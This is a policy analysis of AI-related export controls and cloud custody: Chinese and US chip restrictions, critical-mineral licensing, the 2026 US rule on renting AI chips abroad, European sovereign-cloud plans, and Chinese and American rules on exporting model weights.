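China relies on foreign suppliers for AI chips and risks losing access to them. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In September, the Financial Times reported that the same agency had told large internet companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

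Officials gave most of these instructions privately, so the government can loosen or tighten them without changing a law. It did this in 2026, when it let some H200s in and held up many more in Hong Kong.

Huawei is the main domestic alternative. Its Ascend 910C performs roughly 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of about 12,800, four-fifths of the H200's. It is less clear how many Huawei can make, because its manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines and the United States has restricted sales of the fast memory that AI processors need. Gregory Allen, an export-control analyst, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had also obtained more than two million Ascend chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each 910C combines two of these chips, so they were enough for about a million processors.

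Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ widely. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Huawei's stock of TSMC-made chips may explain part of the difference, and IDC's count probably includes simpler cards. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

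IDC estimated that Chinese suppliers together had about 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025 and Nvidia about 55 percent. Jensen Huang said in October that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero, which seems to conflict with IDC's estimate, but Nvidia had sold many H20s in China before the April licence requirement. Market share is also a poor measure of chip quality, because a company may buy Ascend chips on officials' instructions and still prefer to train its best model on Nvidia chips.

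### How much the mineral controls can achieve

The April 2025 licences sharply reduced exports of the seven metals and their magnets that month and in May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan ran short, and some cut production or temporarily closed plants. The US government soon negotiated a 90-day truce to restore exports. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* argues that the need to bargain over minerals has repeatedly kept Washington from using its own economic weapons, including chip controls. China can therefore gain leverage over AI chips through shortages in the car industry alone.

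The April licences apply to every destination, so the dispute between the United States and China also affected the European Union. *Monitoring tool for licences application on goods targeted by export restrictions* (2025) describes an online platform that the European Commission set up for companies to register their licence requests and any problems. MOFCOM offered European buyers a "green channel", but in April 2026 Zhou could not yet tell whether it sped up licensing.

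Europe's supply recovered better than America's. In November 2025, Chinese magnet shipments to Europe were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, while American imports were down 11 percent. China sent the United States only 17 tons of yttrium between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls. Licensing lets Beijing favour some customers over others while keeping all of them dependent. In a December 2025 survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, reported by China Services Info, 60 percent of the European companies surveyed still expected moderate or significant disruption if all the announced controls took effect, and another 13 percent expected stoppages or slowdowns.

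China's ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States had weaker effects than its wording suggests. Kumar (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, concludes that the United States coped well by recycling and by turning to suppliers in Japan, Germany and Canada. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25,000 kilograms, at a price about 30 percent higher. But Schnebele's figures show that only about 9,000 kilograms of new gallium were produced outside China that year, so most of the imports must have come from scrap, old stocks or Chinese metal, some of it probably shipped through other countries.

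Germanium was harder to replace. American imports of the metal fell by two thirds, although imports of germanium dioxide rose. The European price reached $5,380 per kilogram in October 2025, while buyers inside China had paid about $2,040 in August, according to Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce*. This price gap makes smuggling profitable, as the American chip controls also do.

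Substitutes exist for many uses, but they are often worse, and some also depend on China. For example, silicon-germanium can replace gallium arsenide in certain transistors, and gallium arsenide can replace germanium in other electronics. For many military chips there is no effective substitute for gallium. Using less is sometimes easier. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers together cut the country's demand for rare earths to 30 percent below its 2010 level.

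China's threat to restrict supplies works best on customers who have not prepared for it. Before 2025, most buyers had no reason to pay extra for a rare earth refinery outside China. Each new restriction makes dependence on China look riskier, so governments and manufacturers become willing to pay for alternatives that would lose money in an ordinary market. The Pentagon has guaranteed the American producer MP Materials $110 per kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, when the average market price in 2025 was $69 for the mixed oxide. The guarantee also protects MP if China resumes selling at low prices. Suspending the controls for two months at a time maintains the threat, but it also gives buyers a continuing reason to find another source.

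CSIS says the controls have already "backfired". They have brought money into production outside China, including more than $7.3 billion in US government commitments by CSIS's count, but production there has been slow to grow. In May 2025, the Australian company Lynas became the first outside China to produce commercial amounts of dysprosium oxide, at a plant in Malaysia. This was a month after the new licences and more than a decade after Japan began investing in alternatives to Chinese supply. The fall in China's refining share in 2025 also owes more to earlier investments than to that year's controls, since refineries take years to build. Analysts quoted by S&P Global (2026) expect MP's output to dip slightly in 2026 and that of China's largest producer to grow by about 8 percent.

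New mines alone will not solve the problem. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*, planned refineries outside the dominant supplier country would handle only about two thirds of expected mine output by 2035, and planned magnet factories about one third. China could therefore keep much of its hold over magnets for another decade, though stockpiles would weaken it sooner. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could stockpile a year's worth of their exposed imports for a net operating cost of about $200 million, whereas the full October controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production at risk.

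## Rented computing power and who holds the cloud

A company that cannot buy an AI chip can rent one in another country. Chinese developers have done this on a large scale, and until November 2026 US export law mostly allowed it. Now a data centre needs a US licence to supply them with large amounts of computing power. Governments also differ over *cloud custody*, meaning who holds and operates the servers that store models and data, and which state has legal power over them.

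### How renting works

In a typical deal, a data-centre company buys Nvidia chips, installs them in Malaysia and leases them to a developer in Beijing. The chips stay in Malaysia, and the developer's engineers use them over the internet. They upload their code and training data, start the training run, and download the weights when it ends.

Several companies may stand between a chip and its user. A New York Times investigation, cited by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), found that the firm Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. In such an arrangement, an exporter may know who owns the data centre but not who uses the chips.

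*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rentals abroad provide 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026. Before the new rule, that share was on course to reach 32 percent in 2027. About two thirds of the overseas rentals are in Southeast Asia, so the region would supply roughly 15 percent of China's computing power.

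Nobody publishes figures on who rents data-centre capacity. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

Renting is also much cheaper than smuggling. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. Such a server normally holds eight chips. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour, $3.4 million would rent eight B300s abroad for nearly seven years.

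### Why export law allowed it

US export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long held that selling computing time did not involve moving any of these. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the agency said in a 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover cloud computing, and repeated this in 2014.

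BIS narrowed that position in May 2025. It warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese customers, but only where the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained outside the controls, so a Chinese company could lease thousands of B300s in Johor even though it could not import them.

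### What the November rule requires

The new rule, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, still regulates chips rather than computing time directly. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips, or computers containing them, needs a licence if they know that a data centre in any foreign country will use them to give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The separate licence requirement for shipments to five countries exempts American companies, but § 744.24 does not, so an American cloud company in Malaysia also needs a licence to rent a large cluster to Alibaba.

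"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

The rule applies the same headquarters test as the licences for chip shipments, so it covers customers based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and their foreign subsidiaries. It should cover ByteDance, which runs its business from Beijing, even though its holding company is registered in the Cayman Islands. The rule also covers indirect access, for example through a reseller in Singapore.

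The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US legal measure of a chip's computing power, added up across the chips that serve such customers. Morrison Foerster explains that the total can cover several *linked data centres*, which are sites networked to share work and copy data as a single system. An operator with two linked halls in Johor would exceed the limit if it used 500 H100s for a Chinese customer in each.

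A later change in a chip's use or user can also require a US licence. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later leases 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips have not moved, but US law defines an "in-country transfer" to include a change in the use or user of an item within one country. The operator needs a licence before the lease starts, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

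Section 744.24 has no minimum-content exemption like the one the de minimis rule provides elsewhere. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision because a controlled American chip remains controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, however little of the server's value it represents.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The penalty is unusual, probably because continuing an existing lease involves no new export or transfer for BIS to punish. Losing access to new chips would ruin an operator that plans to expand, but it matters less to one whose data centres are already full.

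BIS will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for a Chinese company that wants to own the same hardware in a third country. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, software that chooses what shoppers and social-media users see. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses large numbers of chips for this, and the same chips can train language models. To be sure the exemption applies, an operator would have to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

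### How many chips reach the limit

The H100 has the same processor as the H200 and therefore the same TPP, about 15,800. Dividing the limit by this figure gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. The number of chips is much lower for a current model. Nvidia lists its eight-chip B300 server at 108,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or 13,500 per chip, not counting the extra speed from skipping zeros. Multiplying by the bit length gives each chip a TPP of 54,000, and 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 is about 222 chips.

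| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 222 |

The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 because the law uses a chip's best score, and the B300 is exceptionally fast on 4-bit numbers, a format that developers mostly use to run finished models. It is no faster than the B200 on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A customer who trains in those formats therefore gets about a third less useful computing power from 222 B300s than from 760 H100s, although the two clusters count equally under the law.

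A cluster at the limit can still train a respectable model. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over a year. Training DeepSeek's V3, which impressed the industry at the end of 2024, took far less computation. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a cluster with 2.7 times the permitted TPP. A cluster just under the limit could have done the same work in about five months instead of two.

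Meta's Llama 3.1 cluster was nearly 22 times the limit, and leading developers have since built much larger clusters. The rule therefore seriously hinders training frontier models but only modestly hinders training a model like V3.

It may also restrict training more than everyday use of models. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so splitting it across several sites would tend to make them linked data centres. Answering users' questions is easier to divide. A Chinese company could rent 200 B300s from each of several unconnected operators and have each site serve different users without any site exceeding the limit.

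### How operators and Chinese developers reacted

Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, cancelled a planned $150 million lease within days. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the lease would have given it access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, in an Indonesian data centre. At November's B300 price, $150 million would rent about 800 chips for three years, more than three times the limit. Moonshot would probably have paid less per chip for such a large order.

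Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. This is the worst case, since BIS may grant some licences, and rentals below the limit remain legal.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. The new rule was only days old, so it cannot have caused much of that delay. One source partly blamed OpenAI's and Anthropic's better defences against *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one. The source expected the rule to delay the launch further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

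Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If so, better engineering can partly make up for a shortage of chips, as it did for DeepSeek under earlier controls.

Domestic chips cannot quickly replace the rest. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100, a chip from 2022. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC also has to divide its factory capacity between AI processors and chips for phones and cars.

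Ronit Jain, who runs the New York start-up Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg that data-centre operators in Asia with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States. Jain's company is building a marketplace for computing power, so it stands to gain from such sales. Its index shows that the rental price of a B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and 24 November, though part of that period came before the rule. The price was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier, and new B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. American demand may absorb much of the capacity that Chinese companies give up.

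The danger is greater for operators that built specifically for Chinese tenants. The two largest China-linked operators in Southeast Asia, Bridge and DayOne, have 35 percent of the combined capacity of the region's ten largest operators, and ByteDance is their main connection to China. Southeast Asian banks have provided 31 percent of the $48 billion in syndicated loans raised for data centres in the region since 2023, and they could lose money because of a dispute between the United States and China.

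Malaysia has the most to lose in the short run. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The Malaysian government told 117 approved projects to comply with the American rule. It also advised operators not to house or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Singapore was more reserved and said it was studying the details (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

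### Disputes over authority and enforcement

BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items. It is unclear whether the act also covers access to a service, and the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to settle the matter. BIS avoids the hardest part of the question by attaching the licence requirement to the chip, but it still has to defend the idea that an operator "transfers" a chip by giving a new customer a password.

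A company would find this difficult to challenge in court. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the federal law on how agencies make rules and how judges review them. Johnson reports that BIS relied on the act to skip the usual consultation. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". If BIS tried to punish the operators of those data centres, they could cite its own opinions from 2009 and 2014 in their defence.

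The role of the Treasury and the National Security Council in writing the rule is also odd. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." But BIS must process the licences and investigate violations.

Limits on rented computing power will be harder to enforce than limits on chip shipments. An inspector can check the number of chips in a data center against export records, but cannot see who is using them. Identifying the user requires contracts, payment records and network logs, which a foreign operator may refuse to hand over. BIS has few staff abroad, so it relies on operators to report honestly and on host governments to press them. The threat of trade penalties gives those governments a reason to help,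 and Malaysia's quick response suggests that the threat is effective.

Renting chips inside the United States differs because § 744.24 concerns exports, and a chip in a Virginia data centre never leaves the country. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. A Chinese developer that rents in Virginia places its code and weights on servers that American courts can easily reach, which may deter it more than a reporting duty would.

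### What American authorities can demand

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, grew out of a dispute over whether a US warrant covered a Microsoft customer's emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that it did not, but the act requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

Under the act, officials generally need a warrant to read the contents of an account, even one stored on a foreign server. To issue it, a judge must find probable cause that the account contains evidence of a crime. Officials can get some less sensitive records with a court order or subpoena. The law covers stored files as well as messages, so it probably extends to training data and model weights that a company keeps with Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

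A provider can ask a US court to cancel a demand for data that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act's own procedure for this is available only where the foreign country has signed a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. The EU has been negotiating one since 2019. European data-protection law does not recognise a foreign court order by itself as a reason to transfer personal data, so a provider may have to break one law to obey the other.

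In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, a lawyer for Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

Encryption helps when the customer alone holds the key, since the act does not require a provider to decrypt what it cannot read. This works well for stored files but less well for AI, because a server has to decrypt a model and a user's question to compute an answer. Some newer chips can do this inside a sealed area that the cloud operator cannot inspect, but the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, usually an American company.

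The United States' power to cut off a service comes from sanctions and export controls, as in the June order against Anthropic, and not from the CLOUD Act. Disclosure and cut-off call for different remedies, although they are often treated as one problem in European debates. A backup copy in another company's data centre, for example, protects against a cut-off but does not keep the data secret.

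### Europe's plans for sovereign cloud services

The order against Anthropic made European officials think a cut-off was much more likely. A month later, the European Commission warned in its action plan on cybersecurity and AI about dependence on "frontier AI systems made elsewhere that others can suddenly switch off". The plan also calls for emergency measures in case a company or foreign government withdraws a model, as Sevenard and Cook (2026) note in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*.

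The Commission's main response on cloud services is its technological sovereignty package of June 2026, which includes the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. When the Commission first announced the act in April 2025, it wanted to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and give public bodies a common policy for buying cloud services. It also wanted secure capacity based in the EU for a few highly critical uses.

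In December 2026 the act is still a proposal and places no duties on cloud companies. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text, which can be slow. The AI Act took more than three years. Member states have also disagreed about cloud sovereignty before. France wanted an EU security certificate that would exclude providers subject to foreign law, while the Netherlands and others feared losing good American services. Drafts of the certificate dropped the requirement in 2024.

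The Commission's framework for buying its own cloud services, in place since October 2025, suggests what "sovereign" could mean in practice. It grades services from 0 to 4. At level 2, EU law applies and authorities can enforce it, but the service still depends heavily on foreign suppliers. Level 4 requires complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies, so a European company that runs a data centre full of Nvidia chips would struggle to reach it.

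The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with EU law. From January 2027, cloud companies generally may not charge customers for moving to a competitor, which should make it easier for customers to cope if a provider cuts them off. France goes further for sensitive government data. Its SecNumCloud certificate limits any single non-European shareholder to 24 percent of a provider, and all non-European shareholders together to 39 percent.

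American companies have responded in two ways. Amazon opened a "European Sovereign Cloud" in Germany in January 2026, with separate local companies and staff who live in the EU. Amazon still owns it, so a US court might find that the American parent controls the data. Google instead supplies technology to S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls. S3NS obtained the French certificate in December 2025. Because a French company runs the servers, an American warrant addressed to Google is much less likely to produce data. S3NS still needs Google's software updates, and the US government could order Google to stop providing them.

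Sevenard and Cook argue that legislation cannot give Europe sovereignty without cheaper electricity, faster permits and far more investment. They have a point about scale, but purchasing rules can help expand Europe's small computing capacity by guaranteeing customers for European providers, as Chinese officials' instructions have done for Huawei. Public bodies do, however, risk paying more for weaker services while the new capacity is being built.

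### Foreign clouds in China

A company needs a telecommunications licence to sell cloud services in China, and foreign firms have generally been unable to get one. They instead supply the technology to a Chinese partner, which holds the licence, runs the service and signs the contracts with customers. Amazon's partners are Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in the north-western region of Ningxia, while 21Vianet operates Microsoft's cloud. A customer who already uses Amazon's cloud elsewhere must open a separate account for China.

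In 2017 Amazon agreed to sell the physical equipment of its Beijing cloud service to Sinnet, its local partner, for up to two billion yuan. Amazon said Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating some of the technology.

Until 2018, Apple kept the encryption keys for Chinese users' iCloud accounts in the United States, so Chinese police who wanted the contents had to go through the American legal system. Apple then moved the accounts to a state-backed operator in Guizhou province and the keys to China, which allowed police to use Chinese legal procedures instead.

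China has loosened the ownership rules somewhat. A pilot scheme announced in 2024 allows wholly foreign-owned companies to run data centres in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan. These companies still need Chinese licences, and their servers remain under Chinese law. The authorities appear to care more about legal power over the operator than about the nationality of its shareholders, at least in these four places.

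### What each custody rule protects against

| Rule | Who may run the servers | Main risk it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US § 744.24 | Any company, with a licence for large rentals to Chinese firms | Diversion of computing power to China | Small, divided or concealed rentals |
| France's SecNumCloud | European-controlled companies, for sensitive data | Seizure of data under foreign law | Withdrawal of foreign chips and software |
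| China's telecommunications licences | Mostly Chinese companies | Loss of state control over services and data | Withdrawal of foreign chips and software |

In both the French and Chinese arrangements, a local company operates American technology, but the local government gains different powers. French certification is meant to keep foreign authorities away from sensitive data, and customers with less sensitive data can still choose an American provider. China's licensing covers the whole commercial market and ensures that the authorities always have an operator they can command. It also makes American warrants harder to carry out, because a Chinese company holds the data.

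The American rule governs what a Chinese developer can do with the hardware, so it can override other governments' choices about data custody. It applies regardless of who owns the data and doesn't specify where customers must store it. Garcia Herrero notes that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall under § 744.24. Even if Finland approved the site, a European company ran it and all the data stayed in the EU, the operator would still need permission from the US government if the chips came from Nvidia.

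## Rules on transferring and publishing model weights

Training a model produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model without the developer's help. China already requires companies to register some transfers, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on the most powerful models. The United States created a control on weights in January 2025, never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. The EU lets developers publish weights and excuses many of them from paperwork, but developers of the most powerful models must still complete it.

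### Why weights are hard to control

Weights are easy to copy. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 1.4 terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could transfer it in a little over three hours. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft. In 2024 the research institute RAND listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the data centre.

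Model weights shared with a limited group can still become public. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public forum.

Publishing model weights can't be undone, because a developer can take down its own copy but not the copies that other people have made. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide by September 2026, according to a commerce ministry official in Yangcheng Pai's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Many of those downloads must be repeats, since automated systems often fetch the same files again, but even a small fraction would be far too many copies for any government to control.

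Whoever obtains the weights still needs chips to run the model. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 1.4-terabyte model would need at least ten of them, and more to serve many users. Chip controls therefore limit what a country can do with weights it has downloaded or stolen.

### The American control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first American export control written specifically for weights. It created an entry in the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending such weights to almost any country would have required a licence. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies could have used an exception, and BIS would normally have refused other applications. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to weights trained abroad on chips subject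 to American export controls.

The control applied only to closed models. US export law generally does not cover published information, and BIS judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The control also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because other countries could download the stronger one. It would therefore have narrowed each time a developer released a more powerful open-weight model. Few models, if any, had passed 10²⁶ operations when BIS wrote the rule, so it mainly concerned future models.

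The Trump administration never enforced 4E091, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing power deleted it, as Morrison Foerster notes. No American export rule now applies specifically to model weights.

BIS can still restrict a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls two parts of that order novel. The department appeared to control the model itself instead of its weights or source code, and it treated giving someone access to the model as an export. Such an order could restrict more than 4E091 did. Under 4E091, Anthropic would have needed a licence to install a model on a customer's servers in India, but not to sell that customer access over the internet.

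### China's draft catalogue

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or allows only with a licence. In 2020, the government added software that recommends content to individual users, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026), a joint notice with the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposes 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The two ministries published it on 16 October and took comments until 15 November.

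The October draft is much closer to the lenient end of the options officials had considered. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, a newsletter article from July, describes closed-door talks that began in June, with ideas ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI).

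The 40 additions comprise 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies. The main AI entries are:

| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data" or passing one of three technical tests |
| Agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of performance |
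| Chips and clusters | None | Design of stacked AI chips; fast links between chips or servers in large clusters |
| Software security | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |

In Chinese data law, core data is the data that matters most to national security and the economy, and important data is the next tier down. The data tests apply to models of any size, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary on the draft from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A small model trained on sensitive geological surveys could therefore be harder to export than a huge one trained on public web pages.

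The performance levels for agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, are unusually specific. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an analysis for the magazine South Reviews, lists three alternatives. An agent's planning technology is restricted if it can break a job into at least 20 subtasks with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of them. Technology for coordinating agents is restricted if at least 60 can work together, agree 85 percent of the time and take no more than twice as long as one agent. The third covers agents that can use at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one 90 percent of the time. These scores depend heavily on the tasks in the test, so an exporter could probably find a test hard enough to bring an agent below 90 percent.

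### The three technical tests for large models

A large model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first condition matches the threshold in the repealed American control. The second suits the models that Chinese companies build. Many are mixtures of experts, a design that saves computing power, which Chinese developers are short of. Such a model can exceed 2 trillion parameters while staying well below 10²⁶ operations.

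Under the ranking test, a model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones, even if it hasn't changed. The ranking test also covers a strong model that its developer has trimmed to 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid the second test. But public rankings disagree, and an exporter whose model ranks near tenth would need to know which ranking MOFCOM will use. According to Yuyuan Tantian, which spoke to two lawyers involved in consultations on the draft, companies that took part now care most about whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

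Rong applies the tests to specific models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 qualify because they exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies through its ranking. Only ERNIE 5.0 would face real restrictions in its current form, because the announcement excludes technology already in the public domain and developers have published the weights of the other three.

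The exclusion probably does not cover everything used to make a published model. DeepSeek has released the weights of V4-Pro under a licence that lets anyone use them, but a company that publishes weights can still keep its training code and data-preparation methods secret. If these are part of the "core technology" of a restricted model, sending them to a foreign partner would require an export licence, even though the partner could download the weights for free.

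### Which kinds of access need a licence

MOFCOM's spokesperson explained the boundary in CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Restricted technology has to move from inside China to somewhere outside for the control to apply. The spokesperson's answers, which describe the rules once they are final, work out as follows for a restricted model:

| How foreign users get the model | Treatment |
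|---|---|
| API, app, website or other online service | No licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| Weights that are already public | No licence |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

An automatic licence still requires an application, but the spokesperson promised that companies could export almost as soon as they filed. An ordinary licence takes longer. Under China's regulations on technology exports, a company first applies for a letter of intent, and MOFCOM has 30 working days to decide. The company cannot hold substantive negotiations with its customer until it has the letter. It then signs the contract and waits up to 15 more working days for the licence. The two waits can total nine weeks, which is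 long for a developer that may release a new model every few months.

The rule is therefore hardest on foreign customers who want to run a closed Chinese model on their own machines. Banks and hospitals often prefer this arrangement because it keeps their data on site. They could use an open-weight model without delay or send their data to a Chinese company's API, but they would have to wait for MOFCOM's approval to run the closed model themselves.

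Automatic licences would also cover technology that Chinese companies send to computing centres they build and run abroad. The exceptions do not include rented centres, although Chinese developers rent a large share of their computing power in Southeast Asia. A developer that uploads restricted training code to a Malaysian operator's servers might need an ordinary licence from China, and the operator might need an American licence for the chips.

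Yuyuan Tantian contrasts these rules with American policy, which it accuses of sorting countries into friends and enemies. It argues that China applies the same objective technical limits to everyone. This is mostly true of the thresholds, but the buyer's country matters in the Chinese system too, because the spokesperson also promised extra help with some exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

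### Registration and the first cases

The licences are only a proposal, but Announcement No. 48 also created a duty that took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register on a MOFCOM website before it exports any of the listed technologies. This includes exports that were already under way on 16 October. It must register when:

- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
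- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- the technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign entity;
- MOFCOM specifically requires it.

The third case resembles that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that became famous for its AI agent in early 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and by August Manus had declared itself independent again. Rong sees the catalogue as a response to that episode. The government could stop the purchase under its foreign investment rules, but it had no list showing in advance which AI technologies a company could not take abroad. Registration before a change of owner would also have warned officials earlier.

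Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If it is, they report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. These questions suit a sale to one customer but fit an open-weight release poorly, because the developer doesn't know who will download the model and charges nothing for it.

Open releases nevertheless seem to fall under the second case, probably because publishing weights under an open licence gives foreigners permission to use them. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement.

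*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same CCTV-linked account as saying that AI companies could carry on with business "as usual". The speed of the two clearances suggests that registration is a formality for now. But it is weak evidence about how MOFCOM will treat less prominent companies, because the only report of the two cases comes from state-affiliated media that wanted to calm the market, and it doesn't identify the models or the recipients.

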